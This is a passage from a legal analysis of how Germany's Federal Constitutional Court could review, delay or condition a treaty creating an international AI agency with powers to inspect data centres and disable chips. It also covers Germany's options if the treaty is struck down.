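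The judges also checked whether the EU's protection of religious freedom fell below the minimum the Basic Law requires. A Verfassungsblog post called this step surprising, because lawyers had come to regard the test as almost hypothetical. The test could be a serious obstacle for an AI agency that, unlike the EU, had no charter of rights or court.

In 2026 the Court rejected two challenges to the European Central Bank's pandemic bond purchases. Both concerned the bank's powers, not constitutional identity. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP)* (2026) requires complainants to answer the government's and the Bundestag's reasoned view of where EU powers end. A later challenge to an agency's decision is therefore harder if the Bundestag has examined that decision carefully.

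### National identity in EU law

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Union to respect its member states' national identities, as expressed in their basic political and constitutional structures. The European Court of Justice and the German Constitutional Court disagree about who decides what this duty involves.

The European Court accepts that national identity can justify an exception to EU rules, but it weighs identity against other interests. In 2010 it let Austria refuse to register a noble title that one of its citizens had acquired in Germany, because Austria had abolished the nobility. But it does not let national courts set EU law aside on their own. In 2022 it held that a constitutional court that thinks an EU act violates national identity must refer the question to the European Court, because only the European Court may declare the act invalid. On 18 December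 2025 it ruled against Poland over the Polish Constitutional Tribunal's resistance to its judgments. EuGRZ's *Heft 21-23* (2025) lists that case under ultra vires review.

The German judges reply that identity review is already part of Article 4(2). In the Lisbon judgment they wrote that the German and European guarantees "go hand in hand". In the 2015 order they added that the EU rests on treaties between states, so each state's constitution determines how far EU law takes precedence in that state. They cited courts in ten other countries that also accept this precedence only within limits. The judges promise to use identity review sparingly and, where necessary, to ask the European Court how it interprets an act before they reject it.

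Sonnevend, in *Das Verfassungsgericht als Hüter nationaler Verfassungsidentität?*, denies that Article 4(2) contains any such exception to the precedence of EU law. He thinks courts share constitutional identity more as a battle cry than as an agreed concept. His objection is strong under the EU treaty, since the Union's duty to respect identity does not by itself let each state decide when the Union has breached it. The German judges have the better answer under German law, because their authority comes from the Basic Law. Article 4(2) only helps them argue that using this authority does not breach the EU treaty.

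The two courts have avoided an open conflict over identity because each can usually interpret the disputed act in a way that satisfies both. An AI agency might have no court that could do the same, and Article 4(2) would not bind it. Negotiators could write a similar clause into the agency's treaty and name a tribunal to apply it.

### Challenging the treaty before ratification

Opponents of a treaty that would let an AI agency disable chips in Germany without German consent can go to court as soon as the Bundestag and the Bundesrat have approved it.

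Any voter could file a constitutional complaint arguing that the transfer leaves the Bundestag too little to decide, but would have to explain in detail which protected principle the treaty violates and how. A parliamentary group could bring a dispute between organs, but only over the Bundestag's own rights, such as its control of troop deployments. Abstract review would be the most powerful route because applicants can rely on any part of the Basic Law and do not have to show that the treaty affects their own rights. Only the federal government, a Land government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members (currently 158 of 630) can start it.

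The Federal President must sign the act of approval before Germany can ratify. When a serious challenge is pending, the President usually waits, often at the Federal Constitutional Court's request. Knecht reports that this happened with the election law, which both chambers had approved in the summer of 2023. The Court published its decision on 29 February 2024. *On the Threshold to a new electoral law* (Kohn 2024) describes the decision as the step that finally made German approval possible.

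The Court can also order a delay. On 26 March 2021 it forbade the President to sign the act on the EU's pandemic borrowing until it had decided on an application for an interim order. It rejected the application 20 days later, and the President signed.

When asked for an interim order, the judges normally weigh the harm of blocking a lawful treaty for a while against the harm of letting an unlawful one take effect. Because ratification is hard to undo, they also take a first look at whether the challenge is likely to succeed. The government would argue that a delay might let someone build a dangerous model. The complainants could point to the exit rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. Winning after ratification would therefore be worth much less, which is a good reason to delay the signature.

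The final judgment could take much longer. The Constitutional Court received the first complaint against the Unified Patent Court in March 2017 and decided it in February 2020. At least five of the eight judges have to find a violation, because the complainant loses if the vote is tied.

The judges could approve the treaty with conditions. In September 2012 they let Germany join the euro rescue fund provided it ensured that its liability could not rise above about €190 billion without its representative's consent, and that secrecy rules did not keep information from parliament. They could let Germany join the AI agency provided the treaty, or a binding declaration by its parties, required a German authority to approve each use of the chip switch.

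### Challenging a single decision

Years after ratification, the agency might order a German company to stop a training run. The company could challenge the order in a German administrative court if the order reached it through a German authority. That court could not itself disregard the treaty on identity grounds and would have to refer the question to the Constitutional Court.

After the Egenberger case, the company itself could not raise the identity claim. It could argue that the order violated its property rights or its freedom to do business, and that the agency had exceeded its treaty powers. An engineer could invoke human dignity if the treaty exposed them to punishment without personal guilt. A voter could object that the agency was taking over decisions that belong to the Bundestag. These are inferences from EU cases, since the Court has never declared a decision of a non-EU body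 inapplicable on identity grounds.

A challenge to one decision is narrower than a challenge to the treaty. The judges would decide whether this order exceeded constitutional limits, and the rest of the treaty would remain in force in Germany even if the company won. Under the Lisbon judgment, the Court is also more restrained here, because paragraph 240 refers to boundaries that the EU has manifestly overstepped.

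The effect of a ruling would depend on how the agency enforces its orders. If the agency needs German police to enter the data centre, a ruling would block the order in practice, because the police would not be allowed to help. If it can switch off the chips from abroad, they would stop even if the Court declared the order inapplicable. The German government would then have to press the agency to reverse its decision, but no German court could compel it to. Review before ratification therefore matters much more for remote powers than for inspections.

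Germany would also remain bound towards the other parties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. A narrow exception covers obvious violations of fundamental rules on who may conclude treaties, but Germany could hardly rely on it after its parliament and President had approved the treaty in the usual way.

### What Germany could do after losing

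If the Court stopped the act of approval, Germany would not yet have ratified and could stay out. No general duty forces a state to ratify what its government has signed. Mayer (2023), in *Zustimmungsgesetz zum Beschluss 2018/994 des Rates der Europäischen Union*, made the same point about the EU election law, which Germany was free to reject. But staying out of an AI treaty could be risky, because the draft by Scher and colleagues allows sanctions and even force against states that don't join.

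The government could ask the other parties to change the offending clause. A declaration that all of them accept is quicker than a new treaty. The members of the euro rescue fund issued one on 27 September 2012, 15 days after the German judgment, and Germany ratified the fund's treaty the same day. The other 16 governments had a strong reason to agree because they wanted German money. The United States and China might care less about German membership of an AI agency.

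A state can use a reservation to exclude or change a treaty's effect on itself, and it does not always need the other states' agreement in advance. Germany would have to make its reservation by the time it ratifies, and it could not make one that the treaty forbids or that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It could plausibly reserve the right to have its own officials accompany inspectors, but it could not exempt every German data centre from a ban on superintelligence.

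Amending the Basic Law helps only where the obstacle lies outside the eternity clause, so no majority could repair a treaty that violated constitutional identity. In 2000, for example, parliament changed Article 16(2) so that Germany could hand its citizens over to the International Criminal Court. An act that passed without the required majority is even easier to fix, because parliament can vote again. After the Court struck down the first act on the Unified Patent Court, the Bundestag passed a new one by a two-thirds majority on 26 November 2020, and the Bundesrat followed on 18 December (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021). New complaints delayed the signature again, but they failed in the summer of 2021.

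If Germany had already ratified the treaty, it could try the same negotiations, but from a weaker position because the treaty would bind it while they lasted. If the negotiations failed, the government would have to leave the agency. Withdrawal takes 12 months under the draft by Scher and colleagues, and during that time German authorities could face orders that the German Constitution forbids them to carry out.
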